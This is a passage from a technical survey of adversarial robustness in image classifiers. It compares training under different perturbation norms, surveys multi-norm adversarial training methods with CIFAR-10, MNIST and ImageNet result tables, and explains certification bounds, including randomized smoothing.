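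- ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on the pixel values
- a JPEG attack, which caps the change to each of the numbers that JPEG compression uses to encode an image
- an elastic attack, which moves pixels smoothly across the image as if it were printed on a rubber sheet

The researchers chose the range of strengths for each attack type so that training against the weakest attack barely affected ordinary accuracy, while the strongest attack either greatly reduced accuracy or made images confusing to people. Poorly matched ranges can mislead, as the researchers showed by deliberately cutting the ranges to unequal strengths, which made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did in the full results.

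#### ℓ2 training compared with ℓ∞ training

Compared with ℓ∞ training, ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy against all four other types. This held throughout the range of radii at which ℓ∞ training was useful. Kang and colleagues also compared a single network, trained at their largest ℓ2 radius, with the best ℓ∞-trained network for each attack. The ℓ2 network did about as well or better against the stronger half of the attacks.

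Unequal training strength probably does not explain this result. The images have 150,528 colour values, so an ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every value by one level has a Euclidean length of 388 levels. The comparison paired each ℓ∞ radius with an ℓ2 radius 300 times as large. If the entries of the gradient follow a normal distribution, the ℓ∞ attack raises a linear loss only about 3% more than the ℓ2 attack. Gradients with a few very large entries would favour the ℓ2 attack, so the match is only approximate, but it is much closer than the one in the MNIST comparison with WRM.

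The result is the most direct support so far for Sinha and colleagues' preference for ℓ2, because both sides used a hard limit on each input. It also holds for the JPEG and elastic attacks, which neither network was trained against.

The attacks had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, so all the accuracies are higher than they would be if any mistake counted. The comparison under ℓ1 is less reliable than the others because the ℓ1 attack was weak. Kang and colleagues used the Frank–Wolfe method, which they considered more principled than the elastic-net attack. But when Tramèr and Boneh tried it on ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it raised the loss far less than SLIDE did. They attributed this to the way Frank–Wolfe shrinks its steps, which gives the earliest ones too much influence.

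#### The harm from elastic training

Training against strong elastic attacks improved accuracy against other strong elastic attacks but reduced it against every other type. Weaker elastic training would have been better unless only elastic attacks mattered. Kang and colleagues pointed out that a test at a single attack size could not have revealed this, because the harm appeared only as the training attack grew.

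A milder version of the same problem occurs with common image corruptions, such as random blurring. Tramèr and Boneh cite two studies in which no single classifier was best for every corruption. Those studies involved no attacker, so they do not bear directly on the choice of training norm.

### Public models tested in 2026

*Adversarial Frontiers* includes two pairs of models that allow a fairly close comparison of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10. Rade and co-authors trained the first pair, both ResNet-18s. The second pair comes from one public code library, where both networks appear under the name Engstrom. The table gives the accuracy of all four networks under AutoAttack at the usual radii, along with that of an ℓ1-trained network by Jiang and co-authors.

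| Network | Training norm | ℓ1 attack, 12 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade | ℓ∞ | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| Rade | ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| Engstrom | ℓ∞ | 4.7% | 59.3% | 51.0% |
| Engstrom | ℓ2 | 26.2% | 70.3% | 29.6% |
| Jiang | ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |

In the first pair, ℓ2 training lost 13.5 points under ℓ∞ attacks but gained 11.4 under ℓ2 and 37.8 under ℓ1. In the second pair, it lost 21.4 points under ℓ∞ and gained 11.0 under ℓ2 and 21.5 under ℓ1. Kang and colleagues found changes in the same directions, but only a slight loss under ℓ∞.

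The radii may again be responsible. If these networks were trained at the usual radii, the ℓ2 perturbations were only 29% as long as the longest possible ℓ∞ perturbations, compared with 77% in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. Training with a larger ℓ2 radius would probably recover some of the lost ℓ∞ robustness but reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

The same pattern appears when the comparison covers many test radii. *Adversarial Frontiers* plots each network's accuracy against the size of the attack and measures the area under the curve. It reports this area as a percentage of the area for an ideal defence that matches the most robust network in the pool on every image. The ℓ2-trained Rade network scored higher than its ℓ∞-trained partner under ℓ1 (64% to 24%), ℓ2 (82% to 56%) and ℓ0, where attacks change only a few pixels (50% to 24%). It scored lower under ℓ∞ (55% to 71%).

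The wider pool contains four ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 networks and eleven ℓ∞-trained ones, excluding one with no robustness to any of the attacks. Under ℓ1 attacks, the ℓ2-trained networks scored between 26% and 43% and the ℓ∞-trained ones between 5% and 17%. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ2-trained networks scored between 30% and 44% and the ℓ∞-trained ones between 51% and 68%. The two groups' ranges don't overlap under either attack, even though the networks differ in design and training data. Under ℓ2 attacks they overlap slightly, with the best ℓ∞-trained networks at 71% and the weakest ℓ2-trained one at 70%.

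Training under ℓ0 can leave a network with almost no robustness to attacks under other norms. Two networks trained against ℓ0 attacks that changed up to 120 pixels ranked first and fourth under ℓ0, but their accuracy was at most 0.2% under ℓ1 attacks and 0% under ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ1-trained network ranked third under ℓ0 and had by far the highest accuracy under ℓ1. If the designer expects an attacker to alter a few decisive features, ℓ1 training looks safer than ℓ0 training, although the evidence comes from only one ℓ1-trained network.

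All ten ImageNet networks were trained under ℓ∞, so differences between them must have causes other than the training norm. One by Chen and co-authors and another by Debenedetti and co-authors had almost the same accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks with radius 4/255, at 45.2% and 46.0%. Under ℓ1 attacks with radius 40 they scored 8.6% and 36.0%, and under ℓ2 attacks with radius 3 they scored 6.5% and 27.5%. The training norm can therefore have a large effect without fully determining how well robustness transfers to other attacks. Architecture and other details of training can matter as much, and their effect is hard to judge from a network's ℓ∞ score.

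### How large is the drop outside ℓ∞?

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, used a robustness-testing framework of the same name to test ten networks from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ attacks. Their average accuracy across several norms was 12.3 percentage points below their ℓ∞ accuracy. Their accuracy under ℓ1, the worst norm for every network, was 23.5 points below it.

The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the detailed results put that gap at 11.2 points, the difference between 23.5 and 12.3. Talluri also lists four ℓ1 radii, from 1 to 10, without saying which of them produced the drop, though the size of the drop could vary widely with the radius.

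*Adversarial Frontiers* suggests that the true drop at the customary radii is much larger. Its eleven ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks averaged about 61% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 10% under ℓ1 attacks of radius 12, a drop of about 50 points. Both the networks and the strength of the tests differed from Talluri's. Talluri's ℓ1 test used only the elastic-net attack and stopped at a radius of 10, while *Adversarial Frontiers* used AutoAttack, which combines three gradient attacks with one that needs no gradients.

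AUTO-ART also checks for gradient masking before the main attacks. Its main signal is an average loss-gradient length above 0.1. The threshold filters on MNIST might not trigger this signal, because they hide the damaging directions behind gradients of zero. Another signal, a gap of more than 15 points between attacks with and without access to the network's internals, is better suited to that case. The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network had 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD and 14.0% under the boundary attack, a gap of 64 points. But AUTO-ART warns only when at least two of its three signals are triggered, so it could still miss such a network.

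## Experiments that train against several norms at once

A network trained under one norm often fails against attacks under another, so one remedy is to train it under both. Networks trained on several kinds of attack resist the combination better than any network trained on one kind, but they usually do worse against each kind than a network trained on that kind alone.

Most of these experiments report union accuracy, the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified when the attacker can choose the norm separately for each input. It cannot exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy, but it can be much lower. Suppose ℓ∞ attacks break 30% of the images and ℓ1 attacks break 35%. Union accuracy is 65% if the ℓ1 attacks break every image that the ℓ∞ attacks break, and 35% if the two sets of images don't overlap.

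### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two schemes, both of which attack every training input once under each norm. "Max" training then updates the model only on the altered version with the highest loss. "Avg" training updates it on all the versions to minimize their average loss. If an image has a loss of 2 under the ℓ∞ attack and 1 under the ℓ1 attack, max training uses only the ℓ∞ version in that round, while avg training weights both equally. Max training is therefore suited to defending against an attacker who picks the best norm for each input. The computation required by both schemes grows in proportion to the number of norms.

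Whether an ℓ∞ or an ℓ1 attack is stronger depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread across the input. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 12 for ℓ1, an ℓ∞ attack can raise a linearized loss by about 96 times the average size of a gradient entry. An ℓ1 attack can raise it by about 12 times the typical size of the few largest entries. The ℓ1 attack is therefore stronger when those entries are more than about eight times the average size.

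Training under ℓ1 needed a new attack, because plain ℓ1 PGD changes only one value per round. SLIDE (sparse ℓ1 descent) moves a chosen top fraction of the values, all by the same amount. It skips values already at the limit of their range if the step would push them further. With a fraction of 1%, each round changes about 31 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. SLIDE was about as strong as the elastic-net attack, which takes more computation. A max-trained CIFAR-10 network had 63.1% accuracy under SLIDE and 63.0% under the elastic-net attack. SLIDE needed 20 rounds per training image, compared with 10 for ℓ∞ PGD.

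### A five-point gap on CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh trained a wide ResNet under each scheme, with radii of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1, and tested each network on 1,000 images.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

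If there were no trade-off, one network could match both specialists, with 71.0% under ℓ∞ and 66.2% under ℓ1, and its union accuracy could be as high as 66.2%. The max-trained network fell 5.1 points short of that. Better training might improve the specialists too, so 66.2% is not a proven limit.

The max-trained network's union accuracy is only 1.4 points below its ℓ1 accuracy, so nearly every image that withstood the ℓ1 attacks also withstood the ℓ∞ attacks. If failures under the two attack types were independent, union accuracy would be about 41%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

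### How training on three norms failed on MNIST

The gap was much larger on MNIST, where Tramèr and Boneh trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks with radii of 0.3, 2 and 10. Among the networks trained on a single attack type, the ℓ2 network had the lowest accuracy against the type it was trained on, at 71.8%. A network without a trade-off could therefore reach the same union accuracy, but max training reached 52.4% and avg training reached 49.9%.

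Gradient masking caused part of the shortfall. Both networks learned the same threshold filters as the network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. The gradient-based attacks used in training therefore missed many damaging ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, and the networks never learned to resist them. Under ℓ2, the max-trained network kept 75.7% accuracy against PGD but only 59.7% against the gradient-free boundary attack.

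Networks trained only on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks had not learned these filters, but the filters became useful once training included ℓ∞ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh saw two possible remedies, training on gradient-free attacks or extending certified training to several norms, but both would require a lot of computation.

### Choosing the norm at every step

Max training runs each attack to the end before comparing them. In 2020, Maini, Wong and Kolter proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), which makes the comparison within a single attack:

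1. Compute the gradient at the current altered input.
2. For each norm, take the best step under that norm and project the result into that norm's ball.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss, and continue from there.

The attack can begin with an ℓ∞ step, which changes every pixel a little, and later switch to an ℓ1 step. Every candidate lies inside one of the permitted balls, so the final perturbation does too. MSD also needs fewer gradients than max training, because the gradient at a given point is the same for every norm. With three norms and ten rounds, max training computes 30 gradients per image, while MSD computes ten, plus the loss of 30 candidates.

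Maini and co-authors reported 47.0% union accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for earlier approaches. They used a PreAct ResNet-18 and radii of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Both accuracies were reported before Croce and Hein found the flaw in existing ℓ1 attacks, so they may be too high.

### Attacks that blend two kinds of perturbation

Union accuracy covers only attackers who use one kind of perturbation per image. Tramèr and Boneh also considered what they called affine attacks, in which the attacker mixes two kinds, using a share β of the budget for one and 1 − β for the other.

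Against a linear classifier, mixing two norms gains nothing. With weights w, an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε∞ lowers the margin by ε∞‖w‖₁ and an ℓ1 attack of radius ε₁ lowers it by ε₁‖w‖∞. A mixture lowers it by

β ε∞‖w‖₁ + (1 − β) ε₁‖w‖∞,

a weighted average of the two, which cannot exceed the larger one. If the pure attacks lower the margin by 3 and 2, an even mixture lowers it by 2.5.

Half a rotation or shift can do more than half the harm of a full one. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial data, a short move can be enough to take the strong feature away from the position where the classifier gives it a large weight. Suppose a full rotation lowers the margin by 2, a half rotation lowers it by 1.8, and a full ℓ∞ attack lowers it by 3. Combining the half rotation with half of the ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by 1.8 + 1.5 = 3.3, more than either full attack alone. Tramèr and Boneh proved that such mixtures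 are strictly stronger than either pure attack against linear classifiers on this data, provided that the strong feature has the largest weight and all the weights are positive.

They then tried mixed attacks on their max-trained networks. For rotations, the attack picked random rotations and shifts within the reduced range, ran an ℓ∞ attack on each with the remaining budget, and kept the worst result.

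| Data set and perturbations | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Tramèr and Boneh considered the last row consistent with the linear result. The 3.1-point drop could come from the network's curvature or from the extra search, but it is much smaller than the drops for rotation. Curvature could matter more in other cases. Tramèr and Boneh also describe settings where a nonlinear classifier can resist the union of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, but no classifier can resist mixtures of the two.

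### Training only on the extreme norms

The result for linear classifiers also helps explain why a model might not need ℓ2 attacks during training. The mixtures of an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ perturbation form the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both. A linear classifier that resists every perturbation in the two balls also resists every perturbation in the hull, including some ℓ2 perturbations that lie in neither ball.

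The largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull has a radius of at least √(ε₁ε∞). To see this, take any weights w. Since Σwᵢ² ≤ ‖w‖∞‖w‖₁, the stronger of the two pure attacks satisfies

max(ε₁‖w‖∞, ε∞‖w‖₁) ≥ √(ε₁ε∞‖w‖∞‖w‖₁) ≥ √(ε₁ε∞) ‖w‖₂.

The right-hand side is the harm from an ℓ2 attack of radius √(ε₁ε∞). With the standard CIFAR-10 radii of ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, this radius is about 0.61, so a model that resists both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks also resists the usual ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5.

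In 2022, Croce and Hein based extreme-norm training on this geometry. Each training batch uses either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack, with a higher probability for the one the network is currently weaker against. Training took as little as a third of the computation that other multi-norm methods needed. Croce and Hein also found that if they started from a network already robust to a single norm, three more epochs of training were enough on CIFAR-10 and one was enough on ImageNet.

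An ℓ2 attacker can't replace the other two without a much larger radius. At the customary radii, the ℓ1 attacker can switch 12 values from minimum to maximum, which is a change of Euclidean length √12, or about 3.5. An ℓ2 ball must have about seven times the usual radius to cover this attack. Training with the squared Euclidean cost of Sinha and colleagues is therefore a compromise between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but at ordinary budgets it doesn't replace training against both.

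### RAMP and S2O at two sets of radii

Fine-tuning a network on one norm can erase its robustness to another. RAMP, which Jiang and Singh introduced in 2024, is designed to prevent this by training against the two norms with the lowest robust accuracy. It attacks each image under both norms, trains on the worse version as in max training, and adds a penalty when the network's predicted probabilities for the two versions differ. The penalty applies only to images that the network still classifies correctly under one of the attacks, so that it doesn't train the network to match its own wrong predictions. To preserve accuracy on unaltered images, RAMP also mixes in the part of ordinary training's weight updates that agrees with the updates from adversarial training.

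In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) added a different penalty to RAMP. They treated the network's weights as random variables and derived a bound on robust error that depends on how strongly the weights are correlated. Estimating all these correlations would take too much computation, so the penalty uses correlations computed from last-layer activations, for both unaltered and attacked images. Adding the penalty to ordinary adversarial training increased the running time by about 20%.

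The table gives their CIFAR-10 comparison for PreAct ResNet-18 networks under AutoAttack. The radii are in the order ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1.

| Radii | Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | Extreme-norm | 87.2% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | Max | 85.6% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP | 86.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
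| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP with S2O | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | Extreme-norm | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | Max | 74.6% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP with S2O | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

RAMP beat max training by 2.7 points in the first setting and 1.5 in the second. S2O added only 0.8 and 0.4 points, and Jin and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary across repeated runs, so S2O's benefit is uncertain.

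The geometry above probably explains why extreme-norm training did so badly in the second setting. If the network trained at the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 radii in the table, those attacks covered ℓ2 perturbations of length up to about 0.61, but the test allowed 1.5. The network had only 25.5% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, although it did best of all under ℓ1. In the first setting, the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also exceeded the covered length of about 0.31, but every method was weakest against ℓ1 attacks. Dropping ℓ2 from training is therefore safest when the ℓ2 radius is small compared with the other two.

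### Separate experts for different norms

The methods so far ask one set of weights to resist every attack. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, used a mixture of experts, a network that holds several alternative versions of some layers and has a small router to choose one version for each input. They built it as follows:

1. Train one network against ℓ1 attacks and another, with the same architecture, against ℓ∞ attacks.
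2. Connect the two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, by the curve (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂, where t runs from 0 to 1. Each t gives a complete network. Train ω with MSD attacks so that the networks along the curve are robust.
3. Pick the four networks on the curve that do best on unaltered images and under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.
4. Use their versions of the three most attack-sensitive layers as experts, share all other layers, and fine-tune the experts and routers.

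Updating only the 30% of the parameters ω with the largest initial gradients cut the curve's training time by 36%, with little loss of robustness. The networks in the middle of the curve were the most robust to ℓ2 attacks, although neither network at the ends had been trained on them.

Zhang and Wang compared the result with MSD and with ERMC, an earlier method that trains such a curve but uses a single network from it. On CIFAR-100, they used WideResNet-28-10 and radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12, in the order ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1. Union accuracy was 18.23%, compared with 15.86% for ERMC and 15.21% for MSD. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with a small vision transformer and radii of 4/255, 2 and 75, union accuracy was 39.65%, compared with 37.52% for ERMC and 35.84% for MSD. They did not include RAMP or extreme-norm training in the comparison.

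An attacker can target the router as well as the experts. Zhang and Wang tested an ℓ∞ attack that tried to send images to the ℓ1 expert and make that expert misclassify them. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 14.58%, compared with 19.71% under the ordinary ℓ∞ test. If this attack used the same radius and the figure describes the whole network, true union accuracy is at most 14.58%, below the reported figures for both rival methods. On ImageNet, accuracy under the same attack was 38.18%, which on the same assumptions reduces the lead over ERMC's reported figure from 2.1 points to at most 0.7.

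This weakness depended heavily on the choice of experts. Zhang and Wang considered only networks whose accuracy under their worst norm was within two points of the best on the curve. Relaxing this limit to ten points raised ordinary ℓ∞ accuracy on ImageNet from 41.96% to 47.53% but lowered accuracy under the targeted attack from 38.18% to 15.67%, so selecting by the ordinary test would have meant choosing the more vulnerable network.

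### Training on 21 attacks

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, trained on 21 attacks: the three ℓp attacks, one guided by a model of human perception, and 17 that simulate changes such as snow, blur, fog and JPEG compression. To measure how training on one attack affects robustness to the others, they first took a CIFAR-10 network trained under ℓ∞, fine-tuned it on each attack in turn for three epochs, and recorded the changes in robust accuracy.

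The entries in the resulting matrix summed to −0.355, so losses in robustness slightly outweighed gains. Many effects were asymmetric. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most of the simulated changes, but training on most of those changes reduced ℓp robustness. ℓ∞ training moderately improved robustness to ℓ2 attacks, while ℓ2 training reduced robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. JPEG training reduced other kinds of robustness the most, and training on pixel attacks reduced robustness even to pixel attacks. However, three epochs is a short time, and each round of fine-tuning started from the previous round's weights, so the order may have affected the results.

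Wang and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the network's weights moving too far while it trains on one attack. Suppose a network has trained on one attack and now trains on a second. For small steps, the average loss over both attacks falls as long as the weights move by less than

2G cos ψ / λ.

Here G is the length of the gradient of the average loss, ψ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient for the second attack, and λ is the largest upward curvature of the average loss. The limit is 0.1 when G = 1, cos ψ = 0.5 and λ = 10, and it shrinks to zero as the two gradients become perpendicular.

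Their remedy is to switch attacks often and choose each one with a bandit algorithm, a method for dividing trials among options with unknown rewards. An attack scores higher if its own loss has been falling and if the losses for other attacks fell while the network trained on it. For example, if the blur loss falls from 1.0 to 0.8 between two uses of the blur attack, and 40% of the training steps in between used ℓ1, the ℓ1 attack gets 40% of the credit, or 0.4 × ln(1.0/0.8) ≈ 0.09, before weighting. Rarely used attacks get a bonus so that the algorithm keeps trying them.

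On CIFAR-10, the bandit method reached a weighted average robust accuracy of 51.79%, compared with 51.50% for a version of extreme-norm training adapted to 21 attacks, 51.46% for avg training and 51.41% for random choice. The standard deviations were between 0.2 and 0.4 points, so the bandit's advantage is small. The bandit method took 2,408 seconds, compared with 47,241 for avg training, but random choice was just as fast and did better on the three ℓp attacks, averaging 53.81% to the bandit's 52.91%.

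Wang and colleagues report averages instead of union accuracy. A model with a good average can still have a serious weakness to one attack, which matters if an attacker can choose that attack. When the researchers added more of the simulated changes to training, average robustness rose but ℓp robustness fell slightly.

### Conflict, data or optimisation?

A conflict between norms would leave a gap that no training method could close. Tramèr and Boneh proved that such conflicts exist in artificial data, but their proof depends on attacks that can make inputs from different classes identical, which is unlikely for photographs at the usual radii. Most of the gap on photographs therefore more likely comes from how networks learn.

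On MNIST, poor optimisation is clearly part of the problem, because the training attacks failed to find damaging perturbations that other attacks found. There is a subtler sign of it on CIFAR-10, in the networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on both ℓ∞ attacks and rotations. Rotating or shifting an image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a simple rule could detect these pixels and send the image to the rotation specialist, and send all other images to the ℓ∞ specialist. This would give an average accuracy of about 77% over the two attacks. The avg-trained network reached 73.0% and evidently didn't learn the rule. (The rule might do less well on union accuracy, which was 65.2% for this network.)

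Conflicting gradients seem to account for only a little of the gap. Wang and colleagues tested PCGrad, which removes the conflicting parts of the attacks' gradients before combining them. It raised average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 points over avg training, with about the same running time.

Extra capacity helps somewhat. When Zhang and Wang increased the number of layers with separate experts from three to five, union accuracy rose from 18.23% to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and from 39.65% to 42.93% on ImageNet. Seven layers did no better than five. These tests did not include the attack on the router.

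Capacity was probably not the main limit in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment, since both multi-norm networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images. However, they did not learn features that stayed robust on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorized the training images because they could not learn features robust to both attacks. More training images might make such features easier to learn, but would probably improve the specialists as well. Training the specialists and the multi-norm network on steadily larger data sets would show whether the gap between them shrinks.

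## Certificates for trained networks

Tests with attacks can overstate a network's robustness, so some methods instead prove a certificate, a bound that no attack within the threat model can exceed. The norm strongly affects which bounds can be proved. The main method for large networks gives guarantees under ℓ2, and another family of methods works best under ℓ∞. Converting an ℓ2 guarantee into an ℓ∞ one divides the radius by 388 for a typical photograph.

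### WRM's bound on the average loss

Sinha and colleagues proved a certificate that applies to data the network has not seen. Let P₀ be the distribution from which n training examples were drawn. With high probability,

max{ E_P[L] : W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + statistical error.

The first two terms on the right come from Wasserstein duality. The third allows for the chance that the training examples are unrepresentative. The bound holds for every θ, ρ and γ at once, so a designer can train with one penalty γ and then calculate a guarantee for any budget ρ. It is tightest at the budget the attacker uses under that penalty.

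Suppose γ is 0.37, the average surrogate loss is 0.05 and the budget is 0.1. Ignoring statistical error, the average loss under attack is at most 0.37 × 0.1 + 0.05, or 0.087. With cross-entropy loss, a misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because the network gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. The error rate under attack is therefore at most 0.087/0.69, or about 13%.

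This guarantee does not say which images are safe, because the attacker can spend the shared budget on a few of them. But the surrogate loss of one image can give a separate guarantee for that image. By the definition of φ_γ,

L(θ, x′, y) ≤ φ_γ(θ, x, y) + γ‖x − x′‖₂².

If y is the network's own prediction, that prediction can't change while the right-hand side stays below ln 2. With γ = 0.37 and a surrogate loss of 0.05, this holds up to a distance of 1.32. Sinha and colleagues note that duality gives bounds for particular test examples, although their theorem and plots concern averages.

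All these bounds require the global maximum in φ_γ. If gradient ascent stops at a lower local maximum, the computed surrogate loss is too low and the certificate may be false. A large enough γ rules this out for the squared Euclidean cost. The bounds also hold for squared ℓ∞ and ℓ1 costs, but no value of γ gives the same guarantee for them.

The statistical error is a more serious obstacle. It grows with the variety of functions the network can represent, and is of order √(m/n) for m parameters and n training examples. For a network with 600,000 parameters trained on 60,000 digits, this is √10, or about 3.2, before multiplying by further constants, while guessing uniformly among the ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3. Sinha and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds may be too large for security-critical use. The certificate in their plots is close to the measured worst-case loss, but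 it leaves out the statistical error. Their separate bound for a test set avoids this error but covers only the examples in that set.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies individual predictions and needs no assumptions about the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To classify x, g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, and returns the class that f is most likely to predict for the noisy input. If f predicts this class with probability p above one half, then g gives the same answer for every perturbation of ℓ2 length less than

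R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

A normally distributed quantity has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a certified radius of 1.16.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would be worst for the defender:

1. An attacker shifts the input by δ, so the cloud of noisy inputs shifts by δ too.
2. Among all base classifiers that predict the top class with probability p before the shift, the one that loses most is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ.
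3. For this classifier, the probability of the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).
4. The probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

In the example, a shift of length 0.5 can reduce the probability from 99% to 91%, and one of length 1 can reduce it to 63%. The direction of the shift does not matter, because Gaussian noise has the same spread in all directions. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same class probabilities as f would make g change its answer. Without more information about f, the largest set that can be certified is therefore the ℓ2 ball of radius R.

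An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε can have an ℓ2 length of ε√d, where d is the number of input values, so a certified ℓ2 radius of R implies a certified ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 5.35/255. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, it gives 0.76/255, which is less than one level of an 8-bit image.

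Cohen and colleagues used smoothing on full-resolution ImageNet photographs, which were too large for other certification methods at the time. The table gives their results for the best noise level at each radius, along with the ℓ∞ radius each implies.

| ℓ2 radius | Implied ℓ∞ radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
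| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.31/255 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.97/255 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

An ℓ2 radius of 1 allows one value to change across its whole range, so the certificates in the second row protect 37% of the images against some highly concentrated attacks. They do not cover an ℓ∞ attack that moves every value by one level.

No one can calculate p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound on it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p stays slightly below 1 and the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

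### Can other noise certify ℓ∞?

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. They were right about ℓ1, where Laplace noise works, and ℓ0, where discrete noise works. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) attributes the search for alternatives to the fact that symmetric Gaussian noise certifies only ℓ2 balls. For ℓ∞, however, the dependence on the number of input values has been very hard to avoid.

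Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered every possible noise distribution. Their argument has three steps:

1. If a guarantee is to hold for every base classifier, shifting the noise by a permitted perturbation must leave its distribution almost unchanged. Otherwise, some base classifier could detect the shift and change its answer.
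2. The ℓ∞ ball contains many long perturbations at right angles to each other. In four dimensions, (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) all have ℓ∞ size 1 and Euclidean length 2. In d dimensions, there are at least d/2 such directions, with lengths of order ε√d.
3. To hide shifts of this length, the noise must spread widely in each of these directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, its total squared size must be of order ε²d², or ε²d for each input value.

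The standard deviation of the noise therefore has to grow with √d, as it does for Gaussian noise. To certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on 224 by 224 photographs whenever the top class leads the next by more than 50 percentage points, the theorem requires noise with a root mean square of at least 155 levels out of 255. Gaussian noise needs about 4,600 levels. The gap is wide, but Blum and colleagues did not try to find the best constants. They concluded that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d is almost optimal for ℓ∞.

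Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion independently for noise that is drawn separately for each input value from the same symmetric distribution. If the two most likely classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the largest ℓ∞ radius that such noise can certify is at most

σ/(2√2 √d) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

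For p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, this bound is 7.07σ/√d, about three times the radius that Gaussian noise certifies. With σ = 0.5, noise of this kind can certify a radius of at most 16.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3/255 on a 224 by 224 photograph.

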